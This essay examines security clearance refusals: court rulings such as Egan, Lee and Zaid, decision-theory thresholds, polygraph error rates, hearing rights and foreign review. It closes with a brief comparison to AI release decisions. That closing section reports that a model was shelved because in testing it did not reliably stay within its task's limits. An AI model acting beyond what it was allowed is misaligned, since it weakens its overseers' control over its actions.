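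In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the Navy. It held that the Board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one, whether it had followed the required procedures, and whether it could have moved Egan to a nonsensitive post. The Board could not decide whether the refusal was right. The ruling settled who decides under a civil service statute that Congress could change, but several of the Court's reasons also bear on whether such refusals are fair.

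The Court wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that officials who refuse one are predicting a person's behavior, not judging their character. It also relied on the rule that officials may grant a clearance only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security. The Board normally requires an agency to support a dismissal by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its case is more likely right than wrong. The Court thought that applying this standard to clearances would wrongly place the burden on the agency, since clearance decisions should err, if they must, toward denial.

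Egan had a criminal record, but the same reasoning covers people who have done nothing wrong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (1987) accepts that outside review would lead to more clearances, many of them for employees who would never compromise anything. In effect, it concedes that the existing process turned such people away.

### No right to the job

Even if nobody has a right to a clearance, applicants can still have a right not to be refused one for a bad reason. Similarly, an employer does not owe any particular applicant a job, but it wrongs an applicant if it rejects her because of her race. The lack of a right makes refusal easier to justify, because refusal takes away nothing that belonged to the applicant, but it doesn't give an agency a reason to refuse one applicant and accept another.

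The argument also suits applicants better than employees. Egan had worked at the base for more than a year when the Navy wrote to him, long enough to be legally protected against dismissal without cause. The Department of Justice conceded that he had a property interest in his job, but argued that it depended on his getting a clearance. That may be a good legal answer, but Egan still lost his living. Justice Byron White's dissent cited earlier decisions on the importance of a hearing before the government deprives someone of a livelihood.

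The National Research Council's analysis of polygraph screening makes a similar distinction between rejecting an applicant and dismissing an employee. A rejected applicant has hurt feelings and has to look for another job. A dismissed employee may also lose the use of skills that took years to build and are useful only in that job, and may end up in a worse job.

### Refusal is not punishment

An airline can turn down a pilot with poor eyesight without blaming her for anything. The Department of Justice described clearances similarly, quoting a Senate committee's view that they should go to people with a clear aptitude for security. On this view, it did not matter whether Egan deserved to lose his job.

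The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an eye test can show that a pilot is unfit but no test can show that someone is disloyal. People may well also think worse of someone who has lost a clearance, as they would not of someone who is short-sighted. The Court quoted an earlier ruling that a refusal does not imply disloyalty, but the dissenters worried about employees "branded" as security risks on false allegations. Spies are so rare that anyone who assumes a refused person is a traitor will almost always be wrong. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals limits this harm by leaving applicants' names out of its published decisions, but colleagues will still notice that a refused employee has gone.

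If a refusal is not a punishment, the refused person bears a burden for other people's safety, like a healthy traveler in quarantine. That seems to strengthen his claim to some help. The Navy kept Egan on full pay until it removed him. It had no job at his base that didn't require a clearance, but an agency with such jobs could offer one to an employee who fails to get a clearance.

### The applicant chose to apply

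Egan's personnel form stated that he could keep the job only if his security and medical reports were satisfactory. He took the job on those terms, and anyone who dislikes them can work elsewhere. This is a good defense of intrusive questions, because an applicant who agrees to an investigation of her debts has little reason to complain when investigators look at them.

An applicant's consent to screening is a much weaker defense of the decision that follows. A student who sits an exam agrees to be graded, but not carelessly. Employees may also face a test that did not exist when they applied, as some scientists did when the Energy Department began polygraph screening in 1999. The choice is also narrower in some professions. A laborer can look for work at a commercial shipyard, but a nuclear weapons designer has almost nowhere else to go. The Department of Justice noted that the Defense Department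 alone accounted for 94 percent of the government jobs that required a clearance. Someone the Defense Department refuses would have few other places to do classified government work.

### Does the agency know better?

The Court argued that people with expertise in protecting secrets must make these predictions, and that an outside body cannot reasonably review them. It cited no evidence that the experts predict well, and in the same passage it quoted a lower court's description of clearance decisions as "an inexact science at best".

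We can't assume that security officials can tell which applicant will leak, even though they surely know things that outsiders don't, such as which countries recruit through relatives and how much damage a particular leak would do. People usually get better at predicting by finding out when they were wrong, and an agency almost never finds out that it was wrong to refuse someone. The National Research Council warns that professionals "may come to have undue faith in what they do".

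The Court also thought that outsiders could not decide how much risk of error is acceptable. But that question is largely about values, and an expert on espionage has no special knowledge of how many loyal people's careers are worth sacrificing to stop one spy. The National Research Council wanted elected officials or their designees to make such choices. Agency heads may qualify as designees, but then their claim to decide comes from the president's authority rather than their skill at prediction.

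Another reason to trust agencies is that wrongful refusals cost them money, though this applies less to new applicants. The Department of Justice argued that the Navy had a strong incentive to avoid wrongful refusals because recruiting, training and clearing a replacement is expensive. This is fairly convincing for experienced staff. For new applicants, the National Research Council expects the government's costs to be small unless the job needs very specialized skills. Most of the harm then falls on the applicant, and the agency has little reason to count it. Officials also have a personal reason to refuse, since they may face an inquiry if they clear a future spy, but nobody will find out if they refuse someone loyal.

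The government's lawyers also cited figures showing that Navy officials often reverse or modify initial decisions to refuse or revoke clearances. These changes suggest that the Navy's internal checks are working, but also that trained officials often disagree about the same person. White pointed out that the Board already judged employees' loyalty, trustworthiness and judgment in other dismissal cases. He thought it could do the same here while giving the agency's view considerable weight.

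### Grave harm and the cost of a mistake

The most influential argument in practice is that betrayal can do enormous and permanent damage, so it is better to refuse many loyal people than to clear one spy. Simple decision theory can help determine how many.

Suppose that an applicant would betray secrets with probability *p* if cleared. Let *L* be the loss from a betrayal, and let *C* be the cost of refusing someone who would have been loyal, including the applicant's own losses. Correct decisions cost nothing. Clearing the applicant then has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is better when

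*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If wrongly refusing someone is as bad as clearing someone who betrays the agency, the agency should refuse only people who are more likely than not to betray it. If a betrayal is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the agency should refuse anyone whose risk is above 1 percent. So the Court was right to worry about requiring proof that a betrayal is more likely than not, since that would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. But an agency could still be asked to prove the facts behind its forecast. The Navy could have been required to show that Egan's convictions were probably real, while remaining free to decide that even a small risk was too high.

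The formula also gives a reason to treat applicants and employees differently. Suppose a betrayal would cost $20 million, wrongly rejecting an applicant costs $20,000, and wrongly removing a trained employee costs $200,000. The threshold is then about 0.1 percent for the applicant and 1 percent for the employee. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of betraying the agency, the agency should reject the applicant and keep the employee. The National Research Council reasons similarly that rejecting a nuclear physicist probably costs more, for both sides, than rejecting a prospective baggage screener.

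Irreversibility raises *L*, because an agency cannot take back a secret once a foreign government has it. But a wrongful refusal can also do permanent harm, which belongs in *C*. For example, a scientist who leaves a weapons laboratory at 50 may never return to her field.

### What the threshold implies for the polygraph

In the National Research Council's example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, about 200 loyal employees fail the test at the strict cut-off for every spy who does. Refusing everyone who fails therefore makes sense only if a betrayal does more than 200 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Among those who pass, there are about 4,200 loyal employees for every spy, so if a betrayal does more than 4,200 times as much harm, the agency should refuse them too. Without the test, refusing everyone makes sense only if a betrayal does more than about 1,000 times as much harm,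 because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy.

| *L*/*C* | Without a test | People who fail | People who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 200 to 1,000 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| 1,000 to 4,200 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Above 4,200 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The test result therefore matters only if *L*/*C* is between about 200 and 4,200. If a wrongful refusal costs $100,000, a betrayal would have to cost between $20 million and $420 million. The agency should keep even the people who fail if the ratio is below that range, and employ no one if it is above.

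These limits depend heavily on how common spies are. If one employee in 100,000 were a spy and the test were equally accurate, the limits would rise to about 20,000 and 420,000. With the same $100,000 cost, the result would matter only if a betrayal cost between $2 billion and $42 billion. The test is also probably less accurate than the example assumes, which would make the range narrower.

To justify refusing a particular applicant, an official has to show that the applicant is riskier than whoever would get the job instead. Grave potential harm is not enough, because every applicant poses some risk, and an agency that accepted no risk would have to refuse everyone and would have no one to do its work. If the agency replaces one person who passed screening with another, and knows nothing else about either, it gains no security, however large *L* is.

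This also means that *C* is not fixed. Refusing one applicant out of 50 for a single post may do the agency very little harm, while refusing all 50 leaves the post empty. When agencies describe the possible damage as immense but still clear most people, they must be giving some weight to the harm of leaving the work undone.

An agency can also reduce *L*, for example by letting employees open only the files they need, which limits the damage any one of them can do. A commission under John Hamre recommended management and technical changes at the Energy Department's laboratories, and the National Research Council argued that changes that made espionage harder would reduce the harm done by spies whom screening missed. Such changes would also raise the threshold for refusing people. Cutting *L* from 1,000 times *C* to 100 times *C* raises that threshold from about 0.1 percent to 1 percent. An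 agency has a weak excuse for refusing loyal people if it could easily limit the damage instead.

Nobody can put reliable numbers into the formula for a real clearance. The National Research Council calls the harm done by an undetected spy the hardest estimate to make, since some spies achieve almost nothing and others give away agents or invaluable technology. It also advised against basing polygraph policy on a numerical cost-benefit analysis, partly because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh a laboratory's morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. These problems are a good reason not to let the formula decide cases, but it is still useful for checking whether a policy is consistent. An official who wants to refuse everyone who fails the polygraph should be willing to say that one betrayal is worse than 200 ruined careers. If the official also wants to keep everyone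 who passes, they should be willing to say that one betrayal is not worse than 4,200 ruined careers.

### Does prediction deny a person's freedom to choose?

Some people would object to a refusal even if all the agency's numbers were right. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood raised the problem in *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979), an article on predicting behavior by statistics and by individual judgment. An official who predicts what someone will do seems to treat him as an object rather than as a person who can choose. An applicant might object that he could decide to be loyal, but the agency is acting as if he had already decided not to be.

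One reply is that people often predict free choices without insulting anyone. A woman who trusts a friend with a secret predicts that he will keep it, and her being right doesn't make him less free. Refusing someone also doesn't treat betrayal as certain, since a chance of betrayal far below 1 percent may be enough to justify a refusal.

Many philosophers would accept this reply. Compatibilists think an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, so they can accept that free actions are predictable. Libertarians about free will think earlier causes cannot fully determine a free action, but most accept that it can have a probability. Pundik's *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* sets out a stricter view, on which free actions have no probability at all. On this view, if it is easy to predict that a man will drink coffee in the morning, he does not drink it freely in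 the sense that matters for blame. On one version of the view, a free choice is one in which a person is torn between reasons on both sides.

That would be a problem for the decision about the man with relatives in Iran, which depended on whether he would put his family before the United States. Few decisions are more torn than a choice between one's mother and one's country, so on the strict view there is no probability to estimate. Neither side could show whether the man was likely to give in or resist. If officials then resolved the doubt in favor of national security, they would be refusing him because they did not know what he would do, and they could refuse anyone who might one day face a hard choice for the same reason. The judge would do better to argue that this applicant was more likely than most people to face such a choice, whatever he would then decide.

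Pundik uses the strict view to explain how criminal courts treat evidence. His argument is about decisions that assign blame, but a clearance decision does not blame anyone. Clearance decisions also have to account for carelessness, such as leaving a secret file on a train, which does not usually involve a choice between loyalty and betrayal.

The objection still has some force, because a refused person never gets the chance to prove the forecast wrong. Limited duties, supervised access and conditional clearances give him part of that chance and also reduce the damage he could do. When one of these is practical and would make the expected loss acceptable, the agency has little reason to refuse him altogether.

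### Judging a person by a group

Suppose a man is on trial for a crime involving an illegal gun, and such crimes are common in his neighborhood. Pundik uses this example to show how objectionable group statistics seem in a criminal trial. Most people think the crime rate should not count toward a conviction at all, even alongside other evidence. He thinks earlier attempts to justify this reaction have failed, and proposes the strict view of freedom as a better explanation. Using the crime rate to decide whether the man is guilty treats his conduct as predictable, and on the strict view predictable conduct is not free enough to deserve blame.

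If that is the reason for excluding the statistics, it doesn't apply to a clearance, which can be denied without anyone being guilty of anything. But an applicant who has been careful all her life may still feel wronged when an official counts other people's behavior against her.

Officials cannot completely avoid judging applicants by the groups they belong to. An adjudicator who worries about an applicant's gambling debts is relying on a belief about how people with gambling debts tend to behave. More detailed evidence places the applicant in a smaller group, such as people who had debts, repaid them and told their employer. Every person belongs to many groups with different rates of misconduct, and officials can't determine which group to use from statistics alone. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is especially hard for espionage, because large groups leave out most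 of what matters about the applicant, while small ones contain too few known spies to estimate a rate.

Some ways of judging applicants by group are still worse than others. At the known rate of around three spies per million a year, a naturalized citizen with a clearance has about a 0.006 percent chance of becoming a spy over a 20-year career. Refusing someone just for being naturalized would make sense only if a betrayal did about 17,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Counting undetected spies would lower that ratio, but the agency would also need to show that it had a better use for the job than giving it to this applicant.

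It also matters whether people can change the trait that counts against them. A rule based on conduct, such as carrying a loaded gun, gives people a fair chance to stay out of the risky group. An agency should need stronger evidence of danger to use a rule based on family, which doesn't give them that chance.

Suspicion of a group can also create evidence against its members. The National Research Council reports some evidence that truthful people from stigmatized groups may react to a polygraph test the way examiners expect liars to. If investigators scrutinize such a group more closely, they will find more of its offenses, even if its members behave no worse than anyone else. These results partly reflect how the agency treats the group, so they don't independently confirm its suspicions.

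An official who assesses the individual rather than the group can correct some of these errors, but only with accurate and reasonably complete information. The applicant often knows things that the file lacks, such as who ran up a debt or whether he still speaks to a brother abroad.

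## What hearing and appeal is a refused person owed?

An applicant can supply facts like these only if officials tell her what worries them and listen to her answer. Suppose an investigator confuses her with another woman of the same name who owes $60,000. She can correct the mistake with a credit report, but only if she knows the debt is in her file.

### What a hearing is for

Hearings reduce factual errors, but they do much less to correct wrong forecasts based on accurate facts. The man with relatives in Iran had a hearing, but it could not change the fact that his mother lived there. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 990 of whom would have been loyal, and that factual mistakes explain 50 of those 990 refusals. Hearings that caught every mistake would reverse those 50 refusals, and the agency would still refuse 940 loyal people.

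A hearing also shows respect for the person, even when it doesn't change the result. That man got to tell a judge what Iran's government had done to him, and the judge gave him written reasons. Someone who is refused without explanation has to guess why, and may well conclude that officials think he is a traitor. Asking a person for his account also partly answers the complaint that prediction treats people as objects.

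Procedure can also stop officials from using clearances to act on a grudge, which is harder when a supervisor must write down a reason and someone else compares it with the file. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a memorandum for the Law Library of Congress, quotes the appeals court that ruled for Thomas Egan before the Supreme Court reversed it. That court thought that without outside review, employees lost their minimal chance to correct an agency's error and their protection against "specious, arbitrary, or discriminatory actions".

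An honest official at the agency that refused the clearance can correct a debt listed by mistake after checking a credit report, but preventing abuse requires a reviewer whom the abuser can't overrule. Americans who are refused a clearance usually get a chance to correct the file, though courts have disagreed since 1988 about when they can take a complaint outside the executive branch.

### From *Greene* to the executive orders

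William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a defense contractor. In the early 1950s the government revoked his clearance over alleged ties to Communists, relying partly on informants he never got to question. He lost his job and could not find another in aeronautics.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene on the narrow ground that neither the president nor Congress had authorized the Defense Department to take away a man's livelihood without letting him confront and cross-examine the witnesses against him. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a system if either did authorize it. Cross-examination matters because an informant may be mistaken, malicious or repeating gossip, and a written summary can make what he said look like solid evidence.

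President Eisenhower answered with Executive Order 10865 in February 1960, and President Clinton set out similar procedures in Executive Order 12968 in 1995. Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarized both orders in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a case about a lawyer who received none of the usual process. The 1960 order covers people who work for contractors. Before an agency can make a final decision to deny or revoke their access, it must give them a written statement of reasons, a chance to reply and appear in person, and a chance to cross-examine adverse witnesses. The 1995 order is the main source of rights for government employees. The table lists the usual steps for each group.

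| Step | Contractor's employee | Government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A written statement, as detailed as secrecy allows | A written explanation, as detailed as secrecy allows |
| Documents | Unprivileged material that the hearings office holds | On request, the records behind the decision, as far as privacy and freedom of information law would release them |
| Reply | In writing | In writing |
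| Hearing | Before an administrative judge, with cross-examination | A personal appearance before an official, with no general right to cross-examine |
| Appeal | To an appeal board, which takes no new evidence | To a panel of at least three, two of them from outside the security field |

The contractor's employee gets a hearing much closer to a trial. The government's lawyer has to produce evidence for any fact that the applicant disputes, but the applicant must then persuade the judge that he should have the clearance despite those facts. Decision theory supports a similar division, in which an agency has to prove its facts but not that betrayal is likely. The government can also appeal if it loses, so an appeal can correct a mistaken clearance as well as a mistaken refusal.

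The tracks differ largely because Greene happened to work for a contractor, and the difference is hard to defend on the merits. A government employee with 20 years' service has at least as much to lose as someone with a job offer from a contractor, and an informant who accuses a civil servant is no more reliable than one who accuses a contractor's employee.

Applicants on both tracks may bring a lawyer at their own expense. Both orders also let an agency head withhold procedures that would endanger national security. The intelligence agencies have their own policy, which Ali describes as guaranteeing written notice, a lawyer, a chance to respond and an appeal.

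An internal appeal can also make things worse for the person who brings it. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's Top Secret clearance after he failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014. Lee appealed to a Justice Department committee, which in 2018 ordered him to take a third test. Before it began, he admitted that he had been a source for articles criticizing the FBI's polygraph practices, then refused to answer further questions about what he had told the press. The committee upheld the revocation. It cited two reasons that arose during the appeal, his refusal and his deception in the 2018 test, along with possible deception or countermeasures in the earlier tests and the rule that officials must resolve doubts in favor of national security. The FBI then fired him. This account comes from Katsas's opinion in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), which took Lee's allegations as true because the case was at an early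 stage.

The share of appeals that succeed is an unreliable measure of how often first decisions are wrong. Frequent reversals, like the Navy's, could mean that the first officials were careless, that the later ones were lenient, or that applicants had paid off their debts in the meantime. The success rate also covers only people who chose to appeal. If 100 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 30 win, the success rate is 30 percent, but appeals have reversed only 3 percent of refusals. The 900 who did not appeal may have had weak cases or no money for a lawyer.

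### Which complaints will a court hear?

*Egan* barred an outside board from reviewing the merits of a refusal, but not from reviewing the procedure. In a passage of its brief that Ali quotes, the government agreed that the board could find a decision invalid if the agency had not given the employee the notice, reasons and opportunity to respond that the agency's own regulations required.

Later in 1988, the Court decided *Webster v. Doe*, the case of a man the CIA had dismissed after he volunteered that he was gay. Singh, in *National Security or Nothing to See*, an essay for the *Stanford Law Review*'s website, notes that Doe's performance ratings had been excellent or outstanding, but the CIA's director considered his homosexuality a security risk. The Court held that if Congress wants to keep constitutional claims out of court, it must say so clearly. It added that a trial judge could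 control the exchange of evidence to protect the CIA's secrets.

For the next 36 years, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of these cases, left open whether a refused person could bring a constitutional claim against the refusal itself. It did allow challenges to the methods agencies use. In a 1993 case, *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg*, government employees objected to having to answer questions about drug use and mental health. The court heard their claims because they were objecting to being made to reveal private or incriminating facts, regardless of what happened to their clearances, but it ruled against them.

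Lee, an American citizen of Chinese ancestry, alleged that the FBI had discriminated against him by race and national origin and retaliated against him for speaking to the press. He sued under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, and under the First and Fifth Amendments, which protect free speech and due process, but the D.C. Circuit refused to hear any of these claims.

Katsas relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some issues to the elected branches. He gave two main reasons, either of which can be enough for the doctrine to apply. First, the Constitution makes the president commander in chief and head of the executive branch, and those powers include control over who sees secrets. Second, judges lack a workable standard for reviewing clearance decisions, which depend on qualities such as loyalty and discretion. To decide a constitutional claim,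 a court would have to ask what motivated the refusal, how strong the government's interest was, and whether the refusal served that interest closely enough. Katsas thought no judge could answer those questions without doing what *Egan* forbids.

He distinguished *Webster* because it concerned a power to fire people that Congress had given the CIA's director, while clearances involve the president's own constitutional power. *Greenberg* did not help Lee either, since Lee wanted back the job he had lost because of the revocation.

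The resulting line is odd, because an employee can sue an agency for asking her an unconstitutional question but not for refusing her a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, which will usually do her more harm. An agency may be protected even if it never formally refuses a clearance. According to the National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, the CIA stopped processing Nathan Mowery for an assignment after a psychological evaluation, and he alleged religious discrimination. Although the CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, declined to hear the case in 2022 because the evaluation was a judgment of his reliability and trustworthiness.

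Courts have been more willing to make agencies follow their own rules. In 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled for intelligence officers whom the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had tried to dismiss because of their temporary work on diversity programs. Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that everyone agreed the officers had no right to keep their jobs. The judges held that the agencies still had to offer them the reassignment and appeal rights in their own regulations. *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit* (Varona, 2026) reports that all but one of the court's judges later voted against rehearing the case. The case was about dismissals, not clearances, but it shows that a person can have a right to a procedure without a right to the job.

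### A revocation with no hearing

Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer, had held a clearance for more than 20 years. In 2019 he represented the intelligence official whose complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called him a "sleazeball" at a rally and later suggested he might be guilty of treason. In February 2025, Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The next month Trump signed a memorandum declaring that it was "no longer in the national interest" for Zaid and others to have access to secrets, and several agencies cut off Zaid's access.

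The government admitted that the agencies had given Zaid none of the usual process, but argued that after *Lee* no court could do anything about it. Ali rejected that argument in December 2025. He held that Zaid was challenging the decision to deny him an assessment that other people get, not asking the court to review a judgment of his trustworthiness, since nobody had made one. Ali also noted that Trump's memorandum did not mention national security, and he found that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government.

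He concluded that Zaid would probably succeed on his claims that the revocation was retaliation for protected speech, deprived him of liberty without due process, and deprived his clients of their chosen lawyer. The due process claim is the most relevant to other refused people. Nobody has a property right in a clearance, but under D.C. Circuit precedent the government interferes with a person's liberty when it both damages his reputation and changes his status, for instance by shutting him out of his profession. Zaid could show both, because he was turning away clients and the Director of National Intelligence had announced that the people on the list had "abused public trust for political purposes".

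Most refused applicants could not pass that test, because agencies refuse them quietly and courts do not treat a quiet refusal as an accusation of disloyalty. Even for those who could, due process may not require much. In a 1989 case that Ali cites, a court found it enough that an employee had received notice of the agency's concerns, submitted written material, appeared before a board and been interviewed by the agency's director. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's Claude models, accepting prompt notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision as sufficient, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

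Ali's order is also narrow. It is a preliminary injunction, which protects Zaid while the case continues, and it blocks only what agencies did under Trump's memorandum. The agencies can still investigate Zaid in the ordinary way and revoke his clearance for another reason. The administration said it would obey the order while it appealed, according to Law360 Pulse's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*, and Zaid got his clearance back. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* dates the appeal to January 6, 2026.

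### The appeal and the law firms

On May 14, 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges heard Zaid's case together with appeals involving four law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. In the spring of 2025, Trump had issued executive orders against each firm that suspended the clearances of everyone who worked there, among other penalties. Four district judges had ruled for the firms. The Justice Department had been ready to drop those appeals in March but then decided to continue them, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

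The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that courts could not review an order denying clearances even if it targeted all Asians or all Catholics (Curriden, 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). He said they also could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance because its holder had refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). When one judge asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client, Kambli agreed that courts could not review that either. He named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the only remedies.

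None of the three is much help to a single engineer who is refused a clearance. Congress will not impeach a president over her case, and few voters will hear about it. Elections and impeachment may restrain a president who targets well-known law firms, but the abuse that procedure most needs to prevent often gets little public attention.

Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, replied that *Lee* concerned a decision about one person, while these orders suspended whole firms' clearances without considering anyone individually. He doubted that the president had weighed all 13 guidelines for each of their lawyers. He also pointed to a fifth firm, Paul Weiss, which agreed to do free legal work for causes the administration approved. Trump then rescinded the order against it, about a week after issuing it. Nothing had happened in that time to make the firm's lawyers more trustworthy, so this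 seems to be strong evidence that the orders were not about security.

Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued that his client had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal. Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that the judges spent much of the time on whether courts could review the matter at all. They had apparently not ruled on the firms' cases six months later. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that on November 19 Clement thought the government might go to the Supreme Court, particularly if the D.C. Circuit's opinion was divided.

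A victory for Zaid and the firms would protect people whose clearances a president takes away openly and all at once, but it would do less for someone like Lee. Singh complains that the more carefully the government singles out individuals, the less likely courts are to intervene. A president who wanted to punish Zaid could tell an agency to open a file, interview him and write that he had shown poor judgment. If Ali's reasoning stands, the government still has an incentive to hold a review, even a sham one. That offers some protection, because a sham review needs the cooperation of several officials who may refuse or leave a record, but much less than an independent check would.

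### What did *Egan* decide?

Much of this depends on the Supreme Court's decision in Department of the Navy v. Egan, which Fisher thinks lower courts have misread. The Court had agreed to decide only whether a statute authorized the Merit Systems Protection Board to review the merits of a clearance refusal. The Justice Department's own brief called the issue one of "statutory construction". At oral argument, Egan's lawyer complained that the government was obscuring the statute with a cloud called national security.

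The Court's opinion nevertheless described the president's constitutional authority over secrets as existing "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Fisher reads this to mean that a president can act when Congress has been silent, not that he can act against a law. The Court also wrote that judges stay out of these matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher thinks Congress could settle the question by passing a law.

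Katsas does not clearly reject that view, because he twice limits his reasoning to cases in which Congress has not restricted the president. He and the critics disagree about what happens when Congress has said nothing. Under *Webster*, courts can still hear constitutional claims in that situation, but under *Lee* they cannot if the claim is about a clearance.

Max Jesse Goldberg's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, a 2022 essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, observed that most courts already treated *Egan* as a categorical bar on reviewing clearance decisions, as Singh reports. Goldberg also discussed John Brennan, a former CIA director. Trump announced in 2018 that he was revoking Brennan's clearance, but it was never officially revoked, and Brennan did not sue. Singh argues that judges may be bad at deciding whether someone is trustworthy but have long experience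 of deciding whether an employer discriminated or retaliated, and that *Lee* wrongly treats the two questions as one.

### Secrets and the burden of doubt

Defenders of *Lee* have two practical replies. The first is that a lawsuit could expose the secrets that clearances exist to protect. Katsas quotes an 1827 decision in which the Supreme Court worried that the evidence behind a president's decision might reveal "important secrets of state". If the FBI distrusts an employee because of something a source in Beijing said, it can't explain that in open court.

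Singh answers that judges can limit what the parties exchange, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Justice Byron White suggested in his *Egan* dissent that an agency that feared outside review could avoid it by using a different procedure, as long as it gave the employee an internal hearing on the reasons for his dismissal. These measures protect secrets fairly well but may do little for the employee. If the government withholds the Beijing report, a judge may be unable to tell whether the FBI's stated concern was real or an excuse.

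The other reply is that review would shift the burden of doubt. A plaintiff normally wins a civil case by showing that his account is probably true. If a judge who was 60 percent sure that prejudice explained a refusal ordered the agency to grant the clearance, a person might get access to secrets despite real doubts about him. But the judge could instead order different officials to decide again, without the prejudice and under the usual rule that doubts count against the applicant. The court would then rule on the first officials' motives, and the agency would still decide how much risk to accept.

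This works less well when the same fact could be evidence of either bias or risk. Lee complained that examiners had asked about his knowledge of Chinese dialects. In an earlier D.C. Circuit case, applicants alleged national-origin discrimination after the Justice Department refused them because they had lived abroad for a long time. A judge would have to decide whether dialects and foreign residence are relevant to security, which is close to the question *Egan* reserves for agencies.

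A judge needs no knowledge of espionage to see that refusing to pay a bribe does not make someone a security risk. Courts could hear claims that a clearance was refused for a motive no plausible theory of security supports, and stay out of disputes over how much weight to give a relative in China. Judges would sometimes draw that line in the wrong place, but under the government's position no court could hear even the bribery case.

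### Review in Europe and Britain

The European Court of Human Rights has required less disclosure than American contractors' employees get. In 1979 Torsten Leander lost temporary work at a naval museum in Karlskrona, Sweden, after a check against a secret police register. The authorities would not tell him what the register contained, so he could not answer it. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the court accepted that this interfered with his private life but found it justified, because states need wide discretion over national security and Sweden had safeguards against abuse, including members of parliament on the board that controlled the release of police information. The court also held, by four votes to three, that Sweden had given him an effective remedy, because several weak remedies, such as complaints to an ombudsman, were enough together.

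In 1997 the Swedish government acknowledged that Leander had not been a security risk and paid him compensation. Officials rarely admit that a refusal was a mistake, and in his case the admission took 18 years. The safeguards that satisfied the European Court of Human Rights had all been in place, but none of them let him reply to the case against him. If he had been able to see his file, he might have exposed the weakness of that case much sooner.

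Britain set up its Security Vetting Appeals Panel in the same year. The panel is independent of the department that made the decision, and it hears appeals from people who have been refused a clearance or lost one and have exhausted their employer's own appeals. It covers civil servants, members of the armed forces and contractors' staff, but not people applying for a first job. It can only make recommendations to the head of the department. An American refused a clearance for a contractor's job offer, like the man with relatives in Iran, therefore gets a hearing that a new British recruit would not get from the panel. But a serving British official can have the merits of his case reviewed by people outside his department, which an American official generally cannot.

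British courts have also heard the kind of claim that *Lee* excludes. The Home Office suspended the clearance of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. He alleged discrimination by race and religion. In *Home Office v. Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed an employment tribunal to examine the secret evidence in closed session, without Tariq or his lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with a clearance, could see that evidence and challenge it for him but generally could not discuss it with him. The court also held that the government does not always have to give an employee even a summary of the secret case against him. This procedure lets a tribunal check for discrimination without publishing secrets, but the employee may lose without learning the case he had to answer.

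## On what grounds are AI systems now refused release or autonomy?

The company that builds an AI model decides whether to release it. It tests the model against a standard it wrote itself, then releases it, releases it with restrictions, or holds it back. There is no tribunal like the one that heard Kashif Tariq's case. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its hacking abilities. Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task.

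### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

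OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the threshold, but it must first add stronger safeguards and decide whether they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Tests can largely settle whether a model has the dangerous ability. Whether the safeguards are good enough is a judgment like the one a security clearance adjudicator makes, since the standard gives no numerical cutoff.

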